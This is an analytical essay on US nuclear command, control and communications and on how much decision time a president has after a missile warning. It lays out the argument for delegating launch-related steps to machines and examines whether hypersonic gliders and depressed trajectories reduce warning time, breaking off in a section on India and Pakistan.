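# Decision time in nuclear crises and the case for delegating launch-related steps to machines

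## From a missile warning to a launch order

Decision time is the time a national leader has to decide whether to strike back after sensors report a nuclear missile attack. It is part of the warning time, which runs from the first detection of the attack to the arrival of the first warheads on the targets that matter. The rest of the warning time goes to assessing the report, gathering advisers, sending the order and launching the weapons. A missile fired from Russia needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast might need half that. These short times are a common argument for giving parts of the process to machines.

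The system that carries warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces goes by the initials NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It takes in sensors, people, procedures and communication links. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American version, which successive governments added piece by piece from the 1950s on. The Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions:

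- situation monitoring, which means collecting and assessing information about one's own forces and everyone else's
- planning
- decision-making
- force direction, which means passing on orders to use weapons or to stop using them
- force management, which means keeping weapons and crews ready

In a surprise attack, the planning and readying would already be done, and the other three functions would have to run one after another in well under an hour.

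Any such system has to meet two demands, which American officers call the always/never rule. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, even during an attack that is destroying radios and command posts. And nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate one by accident or without authority. Cortino and Murphy describe these demands as opposed to each other. Each lock, code and second key that guards against accidental or unauthorized use can also block or delay a launch the president has ordered.

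This section describes the American sequence because it is the best documented. Much of it is still secret, and the published accounts disagree in places.

### Detection and assessment

The first sign of an attack would come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight. If the signal turns out to be a test, a space launch or an equipment fault, operators can discard it without having to reverse any action.

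After its engines cut out, the missile coasts, and large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it. A radar bounces radio waves off the object, so a fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause the same error in the radar. Specialists call this pairing dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 describes it as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles.

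It is a little unclear how binding the rule is. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, treats agreement between two kinds of sensor as a requirement. The Department of Defense says only that two such sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. Hays also allows that a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president. If so, the first sensor's report may already have started the process by the time the second affects how much people believe the warning.

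The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. The Department of Defense divides the work there into four stages. In surveillance, sensors detect and report events. In correlation, analysts combine the reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, staff look at automated displays and telephone the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. Machines already do much of the collecting and displaying, but the last stage, assessment, depends on the judgement of one officer. The NORAD commander uses the sensor data to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way, and can revise the assessment as more data arrive.

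A different headquarters, US Strategic Command in Nebraska, advises on the response and directs the nuclear forces. Hays traces this separation to the Cold War, when planners wanted to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch by keeping the people who judge a warning apart from the people who would act on it.

### Conferences, briefing and decision

As the assessment becomes more certain, officers bring increasingly senior people onto a secure telephone conference. In the series Hays describes, participants first review the early data in a Threat Assessment Conference, then hold a Missile Attack Conference if the signs of a launch grow stronger, and finally oversee the sending of orders in a last round of conferences. Each conference follows a script, but the participants can still stop at any level. In 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false picture of a Soviet attack,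 they did not go beyond the threat conference.

By the time the president joins the call, it should also include the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's chief military adviser) and the head of Strategic Command. However, Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, the advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes none of the advisers joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

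That commander then briefs the president on the options and their consequences, but the briefing does not commit anyone to any action. Planners have prepared most of the options in advance, and a military aide who is always close by carries them in a satchel known as the football. The satchel includes a single page that shows the main choices graphically. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command for other options. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, says the briefing should cover civilian deaths, fallout over neighbouring countries, relations with allies and the attacker's likely reaction. Winnefeld, an admiral who once commanded NORAD, adds that the president has to weigh all this while wondering whether the attack is real.

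According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers must follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, more often than to a refusal.

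The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, objects that launch procedures favour speed over deliberation and notes that no statute limits the president's authority. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* defends the arrangement, arguing that requiring further approvals would add dangerous delays and so weaken deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation.

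Sources disagree even about the role of the secretary of defense. Blair insists that the secretary does not confirm the order, "contrary to widespread belief". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control said the secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, though an officer at the Pentagon could also do so. The Service has since removed that sentence.

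### The order and the launch

Staff in the Pentagon's war room listen to the whole conversation and, according to Blair, begin drafting an order as they hear which way it is going. When the president names an option, they ask for proof of identity. The president reads a code from a card known as the biscuit, and if the code matches, they accept the order as genuine. This check confirms who is speaking but does not test whether the decision is sound or the attack is real.

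The president can freely change the decision up to this point, but the next steps are very hard to reverse. The war room turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short coded message that carries the launch order to the forces. Blair describes one as shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time the strike should begin, a code that unlocks the weapons and another that must match codes in the crews' own safes. If the codes match, the crews accept the message as authentic and assume that the president gave the order. However, the codes in the message come from the war room and the alternate command centres, the only places that hold them.

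The message goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links, ordinary radio, and very low frequency signals that aircraft transmit from long trailing antennas and that can penetrate seawater. It goes straight to the crews at the same moment as it reaches senior commanders, who have no step in the process at which they could delay it. Strategic Command could send a second message to cancel the first, but Blair judges that it would almost certainly arrive too late.

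Two crew members must each confirm the message and act on it, so that one person can't launch alone, and most weapons also carry an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. Missile crews in their underground posts can finish the checklist in little more than a minute, but submarine crews need longer. Blair adds that if the order came with no earlier rise in alert, submarines would surface to check that it was valid. But Hays writes that submarines do not surface to receive these messages, because that would give away their position. Both may be right, since receiving a message and confirming it are different acts.

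Once a missile has left its silo or submarine, nobody can call it back or disable it. Commanders can, however, recall bombers during the hours they would need to reach their targets.

### Which forces an attack could destroy

American nuclear forces fall into three groups, known as the triad. Up to 400 Minuteman missiles stand ready in fixed underground silos, which an enemy can target years ahead. Winnefeld calls these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the quickest-reacting part of the triad. Submarines carry Trident missiles. They are exposed in port, but on patrol they are hidden and their crews can wait months for an order. Bombers are rarely armed and ready to take off in peacetime, so an attack could hit most of them on the ground. In a crisis, commanders can put them on alert or get them into the air, which removes much of the danger.

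A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons to leave the enemy as little as possible to retaliate with. The Department of Defense lists silos, bomber bases, submarine bases and command centres among the typical targets. Such an attack could destroy much of the silo force and the grounded bombers, but it could not reach submarines at sea unless the attacker had found them.

A decapitation attack would kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they could order retaliation. The submarines would survive but might never receive orders. Winnefeld points out that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. The United States has therefore kept spare command posts, including aircraft from which officers can send orders and launch the silo missiles by remote control. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also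 gave military commanders extensive authority in advance to release nuclear weapons. Blair reports that the government rolled back this authority at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. Hays describes classified procedures that still let an officer aboard an airborne command post direct nuclear operations if the ground posts are gone.

A president is under pressure to decide early because an attack could destroy the missiles in their silos, the command system needed to give orders, or both. The president could order retaliation on sensor evidence before any warhead lands, which is called launch on warning, or ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The United States keeps both options open and does not announce which it would choose.

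### The argument for giving steps to machines

Delegation here means that a machine, instead of a person, performs a step of the launch process, and its output takes effect or people rely on it. The step could be anything from sorting sensor data to ordering retaliation. The argument for delegation draws its four premises from different writers, and a writer who accepts one premise need not accept the conclusion. Winnefeld, for example, wants the president to stay in control and to have the option of a delayed response.

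1. Warning times are shrinking. Cortino and Murphy write that weapons such as Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glide missile that can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, will greatly reduce the time for a decision.
2. The decision must come before impact. The Congressional Research Service reasons that if the United States wants to retaliate before an attack damages its weapons or its command system, then everything from identifying the attack to launching has to fit inside the missiles' flight time.
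3. People cannot decide well in the time left. Winnefeld fears that under such pressure a president might fail to answer a real attack, or might answer a false warning with real missiles.
4. Machines could do some of the steps faster and at least as reliably. Hays suggests that artificial intelligence, if people design and operate it correctly, could make warning data clearer and so leave more time for conferring.
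5. Therefore people should delegate those steps to machines.

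## How the minutes for a decision are calculated

Published estimates of how long a president would have to decide how to answer a nuclear attack range from zero to about 20 minutes. Nobody has timed this decision in a real attack, so the estimates are calculated by subtraction. The claims that warning times are shrinking and that people cannot decide well in the time left both depend on the result, and small changes in the assumptions can double it or reduce it to zero.

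### The subtraction

In words, the formula is:

**decision time = flight time − time to detect, assess and convene − time to transmit, launch and fly clear**

In symbols, D = F − A − L, where:

- F, the flight time, runs from the launch of the first attacking missile to the arrival of the first warhead on the targets that matter. If the president wants to save the silo missiles, those targets are the silos. If the danger is decapitation, the target is wherever the president is.
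- A runs from that same launch to the moment when the president is on the line, has heard the briefing and can start to decide. It includes the short delay before any sensor detects the launch. Flight time minus that delay is the warning time.
- L runs from the president's order to the moment when the last American missile is too far away for the incoming warheads to damage it.

When steps happen at the same time, those minutes count only once. The result can be negative, which means that some missiles could not get away even if the president decided instantly.

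The method dates back to at least 1971, when the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas wrote *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems*, a now declassified study for the US arms control agency. The study divides the timeline into the attacking weapons' flight, the delay before warning, the leaders' decision, and the sending and carrying out of the order. McDonnell Douglas did not set even upper and lower bounds on the decision time, because it depended so much on the circumstances. Instead, the company worked out the other intervals and calculated how much time they left for the decision.

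### An attack from Russia

The Congressional Research Service's figure of around 30 minutes for a missile from Russia matches an older one. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives about half an hour for Soviet missiles to reach the silos in the central United States. One chapter examines a plan to put the new MX missile in ordinary silos and rely on launching it before Soviet warheads could arrive. The Office stressed that it was describing a hypothetical future system rather than existing US capabilities. Its timings are therefore engineering estimates, but it explains them more fully than most later writers do.

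McDonnell Douglas expected the warning satellites, which were not yet in service, to alert NORAD within one and a half to two minutes of a launch. Blair reports that warning crews have three minutes after the first sensor reports to give a preliminary assessment. The time needed to connect the president is harder to determine. In one of the Office's illustrative attacks, satellite data show at minute 5 that the central United States is the target, and the president is in contact with the command posts by minute 10. The briefing may then last less than a minute, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear risks.

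Blair, citing an editorial in *Scientific American*, writes that up to 400 silo missiles could leave the ground less than five minutes after the decision. McDonnell Douglas calculated that a Minuteman needs about 150 seconds of flight before explosions near its launch area are unlikely to harm it. The company assumed that warheads would explode high above the silo fields to catch missiles as they climbed, so a missile would probably need less time if the attack were on the silos themselves.

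| Step | Minutes | Source of the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight from Russia to the silos (F) | 30 | Congressional Research Service; Office of Technology Assessment |
| Satellites detect the launch and NORAD gets the report | 2 | McDonnell Douglas, upper end of its range |
| Crews make a preliminary assessment | 3 | Blair |
| Officers get the president onto the conference | 5 | Assumption, taken from an Office of Technology Assessment example |
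| Strategic Command briefs the president | 1 | *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, rounded up |
| **Detect, assess and convene (A)** | **11** | Sum |
| War room sends the order and crews launch every silo missile | 5 | Blair, rounded up |
| Last missile flies clear | 2.5 | McDonnell Douglas |
| **Transmit, launch and fly clear (L)** | **7.5** | Sum |
| **Left for the decision (D)** | **11.5** | 30 − 11 − 7.5 |

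The president could begin deciding 11 minutes after the Russian launch and would have to finish 22.5 minutes after it. The Office's deadline is similar. In its examples, the president gives the order at minute 20, and the Office assumes 5 to 10 minutes for a decision after minute 15.

However, this schedule only works if the president will decide on the satellite report alone. Ground radars detect the missiles much later, 12 to 15 minutes after launch according to McDonnell Douglas and about 15 according to the Office. The Office expected satellites to count the missiles almost at once and to show, a few minutes later, roughly which part of the country was under attack. Radars could also predict which groups of silos and which cities the warheads would hit, which the satellites of the time could not do.

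A president who waited until minute 15 for the radars would have 7.5 minutes left. If NORAD then took another three minutes to revise its assessment, and Strategic Command another minute to brief the president again, 3.5 minutes would remain. Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the first can therefore take up to eight minutes, longer than any single delay in the table.

### When one step takes longer

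Each extra minute in a step that everyone else has to wait for leaves one minute less for the decision. If it took seven minutes instead of five to get the president onto the conference, the time to decide would fall from 11.5 minutes to 9.5, a loss of about a sixth. Two extra minutes of reassessment after the radar report would cause a larger proportional loss, from 3.5 minutes to 1.5. If the president was going to wait for the radars anyway, two more minutes of convening would not shorten the decision time, because the president would still join the call before the radars reported.

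Some of the values in the table are uncertain by far more than two minutes. McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to send the order and another 11 for the missile crews to decode it, check it and launch. A typical crew needed less time, but the Air Force had set the interval to suit the slowest crew, for two reasons. Any launch control centre in a squadron could cancel the launch commands of the others, so one crew still working through the message could block the rest. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that they would arrive in the planned order and not destroy one another over the same targets. The standard had apparently once been six minutes, but some crews could not meet it.

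With the 1971 values, L rises from 7.5 minutes to 17.5 and the president's share falls from 11.5 minutes to 1.5. It is hard to know how much weight to give these values. The company admitted that it had no detailed information about the Minuteman command structure. Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson 2018, *Q&A*, an interview in Princeton's alumni magazine), gives the crews little more than a minute. In BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), he says the launch procedure has not changed in any major way since he served. Perhaps the shorter figure covers only the checklist and the longer one includes a fixed wait for everyone to be ready.

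### A submarine near the coast

Blair and the Congressional Research Service give 15 minutes for a submarine missile. If every other step takes as long as before, the time left for a decision is 15 − 11 − 7.5, or minus 3.5 minutes. The last silo missiles would still be in danger when the warheads arrived, however quickly the president decided. If the president were already on a secure line, the five minutes for convening would not be needed, leaving 1.5 minutes to decide.

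Similarly, McDonnell Douglas calculated that, with the sensors and crew procedures of 1971, the first Minuteman could not be safe until 1,275 seconds (just over 21 minutes) after an attack began, even if leaders took no time to decide. Soviet submarine missiles could reach the silo fields in 8 to 14 minutes. The company thought that keeping Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the coast might solve the problem, though leaders would still have had less than two minutes to decide.

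But a submarine's first targets might not be silos. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that Soviet submarines near the American coast did not carry enough accurate missiles to be a main threat to the silos. It expected them to aim at command posts and communications centres, and gave flight times of 5 to 10 minutes to coastal targets such as Washington. The president would have to get an order out before the capital was hit, but the American missiles would not need to be clear of their silos by then, because the warheads aimed at them would still be on their way from Russia. L therefore shrinks to the couple of minutes that Blair allows for preparing and sending the order.

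| | Silos | Washington, usual delays | Washington, president reached by minute 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time (F) | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Detect, assess and convene (A) | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Time needed after the decision (L) | 7.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Left for the decision (D) | −3.5 | −3 | 3 |

The last column follows one of the Office's examples, in which procedures already in place let the command posts and the president talk five minutes into the attack. The president authorises a launch in case Washington is destroyed and chooses among the options. Warheads hit the capital at about minute 10, and officers aboard an airborne command post carry out the president's choice at minute 15. In another version of the same attack, the command post loses contact with Washington, nobody can establish a successor in time, and the silo missiles are not launched. The Office offered these examples to show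 how the equipment might work and did not claim that either was plausible.

### Why the published estimates differ

The lowest well-known figure comes from *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an illustrated timeline on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website by Jeffrey Lewis, who directs a nonproliferation programme at the James Martin Center in California. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2016) credits his colleague Dave Schmerler as co-author. The highest recent figure is in an issue brief for the same website by Brown, also of the James Martin Center. The brief quotes a 2012 report from Global Zero, the disarmament group that Blair helped to found. Two press accounts give figures in between. The Japan Times (2017) asked Blair about an attack with 100 missiles at three in the morning, and Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine, gives its own estimate.

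| Estimate | Minutes for the president | Basis or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | 2 to 3 at best | Reconstruction by outside researchers; allows for checking whether the alarm is false |
| Blair, 2018 | 6 or less | "Some high-threat situations"; no source cited for the figure |
| Responsible Statecraft | Under 7 | After detection, confirmation and notification |
| Congressional Research Service, May 2024 | Under 10 | Unnamed "analysts" |
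| *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* | Fewer than 10 | No source given; follows a briefing of under a minute |
| Blair in The Japan Times | 10 at most | President asleep when the warning comes |
| Global Zero, quoted by Brown | 12 at most | After warning crews report and commanders set out the options |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1981 | Under 15; 5 to 10; or 20 down to none | Engineering estimates for a hypothetical system |

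Most of these estimates are upper limits, so they conflict less than they seem to. A president with three minutes does have "under 10". Much of the remaining gap could come from when each author starts counting the president's time. The worked example gives 11.5 minutes if the count starts with the satellite report, 7.5 if it starts with the radars, and 3.5 if NORAD and Strategic Command then repeat their work. One set of values therefore produces nearly the whole range from Global Zero to Lewis. The authors may not have reasoned this way, but they could agree on every measured time and still publish very different estimates.

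The Office's estimate of 5 to 10 minutes starts halfway through the missiles' flight, once the sensors can predict where the warheads will land. Its figure of 20 minutes is an upper limit for the most favourable case, and its figure of zero applies if nobody can reach the president.

Brown also gives a much larger figure, 18 to 28 minutes, which readers could easily mistake for decision time, but it includes warning and assessment as well. He gets it by subtracting only the time needed to launch, two minutes for silo missiles and 12 for submarines, from the flight time. The 18-minute figure is also too strict, because submarines hidden at sea do not have to fire before the warheads land.

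Estimates vary even when they come from the same author. Blair's went from 10 minutes to six within a few months, though for different situations. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2016 magazine article by Lewis with a "four-minute window" for presidents in its title, which is one or two minutes longer than his timeline allows. Because the answer depends so much on each step, differences of this size are to be expected, and a gap of two or three minutes between sources means little.

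### What is official and what is secret

None of the recent estimates is an official measurement. The Congressional Research Service works for Congress, but it credits its figure to unnamed analysts and takes its launch times from Blair. The 2016 edition of Lewis's timeline, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative as *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, carries a notice that the organisation had not independently verified it. Sources that give "under 10 minutes" may be repeating one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

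Blair probably had the best access of the group. He served in a launch crew, directed a project at the Office of Technology Assessment, and wrote a highly classified study of nuclear command systems there. His figures therefore deserve some extra weight, though outsiders cannot check them against the study.

The 1981 report drew on secret material too. The Office said that security rules forced it to leave out some of the supporting analysis, and it planned a classified annex. More recent quantitative performance data are also classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapons and their command links. Without these data, nobody outside the government can replace the assumptions in the table with measured times.

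Official statements tend to promise more time without giving a number. Brown quotes the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy, which aimed "to maximize the time available to the President" and proposed spending on the command system for that purpose. In 2013 the administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack. In 2018 Blair wrote that exercises still pressed the president to decide within minutes.

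The Congressional Research Service has also kept revising its publications. It published the primer with the estimate of under 10 minutes in May 2024 and revised it that December. The primer is now titled *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (Woolf, 2024). A separate primer on NC3, updated in August 2025 and January 2026, refers readers to that paper on launch authority. Dumbacher, a former government official, is even vaguer in the recent *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that a flight of about 30 minutes leaves the president "only a few moments".

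### What the figures leave out

The table allows five minutes to get the president onto a secure line. That may be reasonable if the president is awake in the White House, but the warning could come at any hour, and the president could be almost anywhere. The Office of Technology Assessment raised the cases of a president travelling abroad or shaking hands in a crowd. It thought planners could devise procedures for these cases, though the president might find them a burden. Blair writes that secure communications are far less reliable when the president is travelling or when staff are moving the president to a safe place. McDonnell Douglas warned that if a complete surprise attack hit Washington early, just assembling the leaders and working out who was in charge could take hours.

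Most estimates also assume that the equipment works. In one of the Office's examples, a single warhead from a submarine explodes very high over the eastern United States seven minutes into the attack. It harms no people or buildings, but the electromagnetic pulse and the disturbed upper atmosphere disrupt some long-range radio and telephone lines. The satellite links survive in that example. If they failed, officers would take longer to reach the president and to send the order, and both delays would reduce the time left for a decision. The Nautilus Institute suspects that Strategic Command's methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in wartime.

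Advance warning gives the president more time to decide. Specialists distinguish strategic warning, signs that an attack is coming, from tactical warning, evidence that one is under way. McDonnell Douglas expected most of the leaders' delays to disappear after a period of rising tension, since they could move to safe places, review the options and settle on a course of action beforehand. In the first example, a president who was already on the line and knew the options would not need the six minutes for convening and briefing, so the decision time would rise from 11.5 minutes to 17.5. The president would also have done much of the thinking in the hours or days before any missile was launched, which the formula does not count.

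Officers have tried to gain time in a similar way in peacetime. According to Blair, Strategic Command now tries to begin the emergency conference before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has left the ground. As a result, officers have more than once alerted presidents to launches whose purpose was still unclear. Starting earlier gives the president more time to decide, but with poorer information.

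There is also too little time to draw up a new plan, which Blair notes could take hours or days. A president with 11 minutes could therefore realistically only pick a prepared option or decide not to launch.

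## Whether newer weapons and shorter distances leave less time

Cortino and Murphy write that Russia's Avangard glider will greatly reduce the time for a decision, which could mean any of three things. The weapon might arrive sooner. Sensors might detect it later, so officers would start assessing the attack and calling the president later. Or sensors might detect it early enough but not show where it is heading, so the president would have as many minutes as before but know less. People who say that warning times are shrinking often don't distinguish these claims, though each needs its own evidence and may be true of some weapons and not others.

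### Depressed trajectories

After its engines cut out, a ballistic missile coasts to its target much as a thrown ball does. Over long distances, the arc that takes the least energy is very high. If the target is much closer than the missile's full range, the missile can use its spare energy to fly a lower path, called a depressed trajectory. This path is shorter, and more of the missile's speed goes into covering ground instead of gaining height.

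Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, calculated how much time a depressed trajectory could save a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). They built a computer model of the American Trident II from published data. On the usual arc, the model missile climbs to 1,340 km and takes about 29 minutes to fly 7,400 km. Over 1,850 km, it takes 12.5 minutes on the usual arc but only about 7 on a depressed trajectory. A depressed flight of 3,000 km takes about 10 minutes. Flattening the path further hardly helps, because the missile then meets more air. Removing all but one of the warheads makes the missile faster, but saves only about a minute and a half over 3,000 km.

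Warheads are less accurate on depressed trajectories. They enter the dense part of the atmosphere at 5 to 10 degrees from the horizontal, compared with about 40 degrees on the usual arc over 1,850 km, so they spend longer in air whose winds and density nobody can predict exactly. At long range on the usual arc, half of the Trident II's warheads should land within 130 metres of the target. For the depressed paths, Gronlund and Wright calculated typical errors of 0.7 to 7.4 km along the line of flight. That is accurate enough to wreck bombers on an airfield but far too inaccurate to destroy a missile in its silo. To destroy silos and other hardened targets, the attacker would need manoeuvring warheads that could steer into a steeper dive.

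In 1992, the main worry was that missiles launched from submarines would catch American bombers on the ground. Crews on alert needed 7 to 10 minutes after a launch to get airborne, and nearly all the bomber bases were within 2,000 km of a coast. But the United States had taken its bombers off daily alert in autumn 1991. In a peacetime surprise attack today, a missile on the ordinary 12.5-minute trajectory would probably catch most of them on the ground too, so the faster trajectory would gain the attacker little.

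It would gain more against a capital city. In the earlier example of a ten-minute flight to Washington, a president reached by minute 5 had three minutes to decide. A seven-minute flight would leave no time. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 estimates already allowed for flights that short, so the danger is not new.

It was also unclear whether the Soviet Union could fly its missiles this way. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories*, a once secret memorandum of 1982, concluded that none of the submarine missiles then in service could do so without changes so extensive that Moscow was unlikely to make them. The oldest, the SS-N-6, had a single steering programme stored permanently in an analogue computer. The SS-N-8 corrected its course by sighting a star during flight, and the time this took would have kept its shortest flight above nine minutes even with new steering. The memorandum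 also estimated that a shallow re-entry at 5 degrees would heat the inside of one type of warhead by 57°C, when Soviet designers seemed to allow a rise of no more than 5°C.

The CIA analysts had tactical doubts as well. Soviet submarines had moved to patrol areas near home, where they were safer, and the United States might notice if many of them approached its coast. A submarine with 12 missiles also needed four or five minutes to launch them all, so the last would arrive that much later than the first.

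Ten years later, Gronlund and Wright thought that four of the six types of submarine missile Russia had inherited could probably fly depressed trajectories. They inferred this mainly from the missiles' range and conceded that the guidance systems might be hard to reprogram. The CIA had looked more closely at the hardware, but its conclusions apply to missiles designed decades ago and are weak evidence about newer ones. Gronlund and Wright, like the CIA, expected that a country would have to test such flights first, and the CIA was confident it would detect Soviet tests. Gronlund and Wright therefore proposed limiting how low existing missiles could fly in tests.

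### How fast a glider is

Like a ballistic missile, a boost-glide vehicle starts out on a large rocket. It separates from the rocket, coasts briefly above the atmosphere, re-enters it, pulls up and then glides at a height of several tens of kilometres. Its shape generates lift, which keeps it up and lets it turn. Near the target it dives. Such weapons are usually called hypersonic, meaning faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), but long-range ballistic missiles are hypersonic too.

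*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a hypersonic glider with a ballistic missile launched on an identical rocket. The glider, based on the American HTV-2 test vehicle, starts to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km per second. Drag then slows it continuously. A glider that begins at 6 km per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. A ballistic missile avoids this loss because it spends most of its flight above the atmosphere.

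Over intercontinental distances, the glider was slower than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory and somewhat faster than one on the usual high arc. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time available to respond.

That conclusion depends partly on which ballistic missile is used for comparison. Published American timelines assume the usual arc, which takes about 30 minutes, and the glider saves some time by comparison. For a target 8,100 km away, it has 5,000 km left to glide, which would take another 13.7 minutes if it lost no speed, or nearly 24 minutes in total. The glider therefore cannot save much more than six minutes, and drag makes the actual saving smaller. A saving of three minutes, for example, would cut the president's 11.5 minutes to 8.5. That loss matters, but Russia could take away more time by flying ordinary long-range missiles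 on depressed trajectories, if it were willing to give up some accuracy.

The model describes an American test vehicle, and Avangard may perform differently. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1*, write that Russia has put Avangard on its SS-19 missiles but that its capabilities are not known. The same physics would still apply, so a better shape would reduce Avangard's drag but not eliminate it.

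Most other hypersonic weapons have much shorter ranges. Russia's ship-launched Tsirkon, a cruise missile powered by an engine throughout its flight, reportedly flies 400 to 1,000 km at Mach 6 to 8 (Wright and Tracy, 2023, *Hypersonic Weapons*). At those speeds it would need roughly seven to nine minutes to cover 1,000 km, while a Trident on a depressed trajectory covers nearly twice that distance in about seven minutes. China's DF-17 missile carries a glider with a reported range of 1,200 km, enough to reach bases in Asia but not silos in Nebraska.

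### Whether sensors see them later

The claim that gliders evade warning systems is true of ground radar. A radar cannot detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth, and a glider flies far lower than a ballistic warhead. According to Tracy and Wright, the glider stays hidden until it is within a few hundred kilometres of the radar.

Satellites, however, should detect a glider's launch as quickly as any other, because its rocket is just as bright. The glider also gets hot, with a surface temperature well above 1,000 degrees Celsius for much of its flight. Tracy and Wright compared the infrared light it would give off with what American satellites can probably detect. If a glider starts its glide at 6 km per second, the older satellites, which date from the 1970s, should see it for the first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum distance. The newer ones should be able to follow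 it almost to the end.

The sensitivity of these satellites is secret. The estimate for the older ones is based on their routine detection of small Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the estimate for the newer ones on a study of a hypothetical similar system. The argument is stronger for launch detection than for tracking, because detecting a launch requires only seeing the rocket plume.

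So the first warning of a glider attack should come no later than usual, but confirmation by a second kind of sensor could come too late. Against ordinary missiles from Russia, a president who waits for the radars still has a few minutes left. If a radar near the target first detects a glider 500 km away, moving at 3 km per second, less than three minutes remain, too few to launch the silo missiles. Radars in Alaska or Greenland might detect the glider sooner if it passed close to them, but it could steer around them. A president who insisted on dual phenomenology might therefore have to give up launching before impact, even though the flight takes about as long as before. This seems to me the most serious objection to Tracy and Wright, and they do not answer it.

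Newer satellites help with only part of this problem. The US Space Development Agency has begun building a "tracking layer" of infrared satellites in low orbit. The older warning satellites are about 36,000 km up, and an identical sensor only 1,000 km from a glider would receive more than a thousand times as much of its light. Many satellites are needed because each sees much less of the Earth from low orbit. The new satellites should be able to follow a cooler, slower glider and fix its position more precisely. They could also show that a first report was not caused by a fault in one satellite. But they detect heat, as the older satellites do, so they don't provide a second kind of sensor, as radar does.

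Low-flying cruise missiles are slower than gliders but can arrive with less warning. A missile flying at 50 metres stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is less than 30 km away, and its small booster may be much harder for satellites to notice than a large rocket. But its limited range means that an attacker first has to bring a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close.

An attacker could also delay detection by disabling the warning satellites. Hays lists Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons among the new pressures on the American command system. If radar gave the first report of a Russian attack at minute 15, and every later step took its usual time, the president would be ready to decide at minute 24. The American missiles would need another 7.5 minutes to get clear, so the decision time would be minus 1.5 minutes. This is a much bigger loss of time than any glider causes.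 But an attack on the satellites would itself be a warning, and might put the president on a secure line before any missiles were launched.

### Not knowing the target

Once a ballistic missile's engines have stopped, its path is largely fixed, and computers can predict roughly where the warheads will land. A glider can still turn, so the president cannot tell from its current position where it will end up. Tracy and Wright calculate that one starting at 6.1 km per second could glide as far as about 7,600 km. It could also turn well to either side, but it would then travel less far.

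They argue that this uncertainty becomes small. By the time a glider is too slow and cool for the newer satellites to see, it can travel at most another 400 km forwards or 200 km sideways, so its possible targets lie in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. But by then the warheads are minutes away. On the American schedule, the president begins to decide at minute 11, when the glider has only just started to glide and could be heading for a silo field, a bomber base or the capital, each with a different deadline for the decision.

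How much this matters depends on the size of the attack. A president who sees hundreds of ordinary missiles and some gliders learns most of what there is to know from the missiles. A few gliders on their own would be much harder to interpret, but they could not destroy enough American forces to make a quick response necessary.

### India and Pakistan

Some countries have never had 30 minutes. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, worked out flight times between India and Pakistan with a method simple enough to use on the back of an envelope. For short distances on the most efficient arc, the coasting time is approximately

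**T = √(2d ÷ g)**

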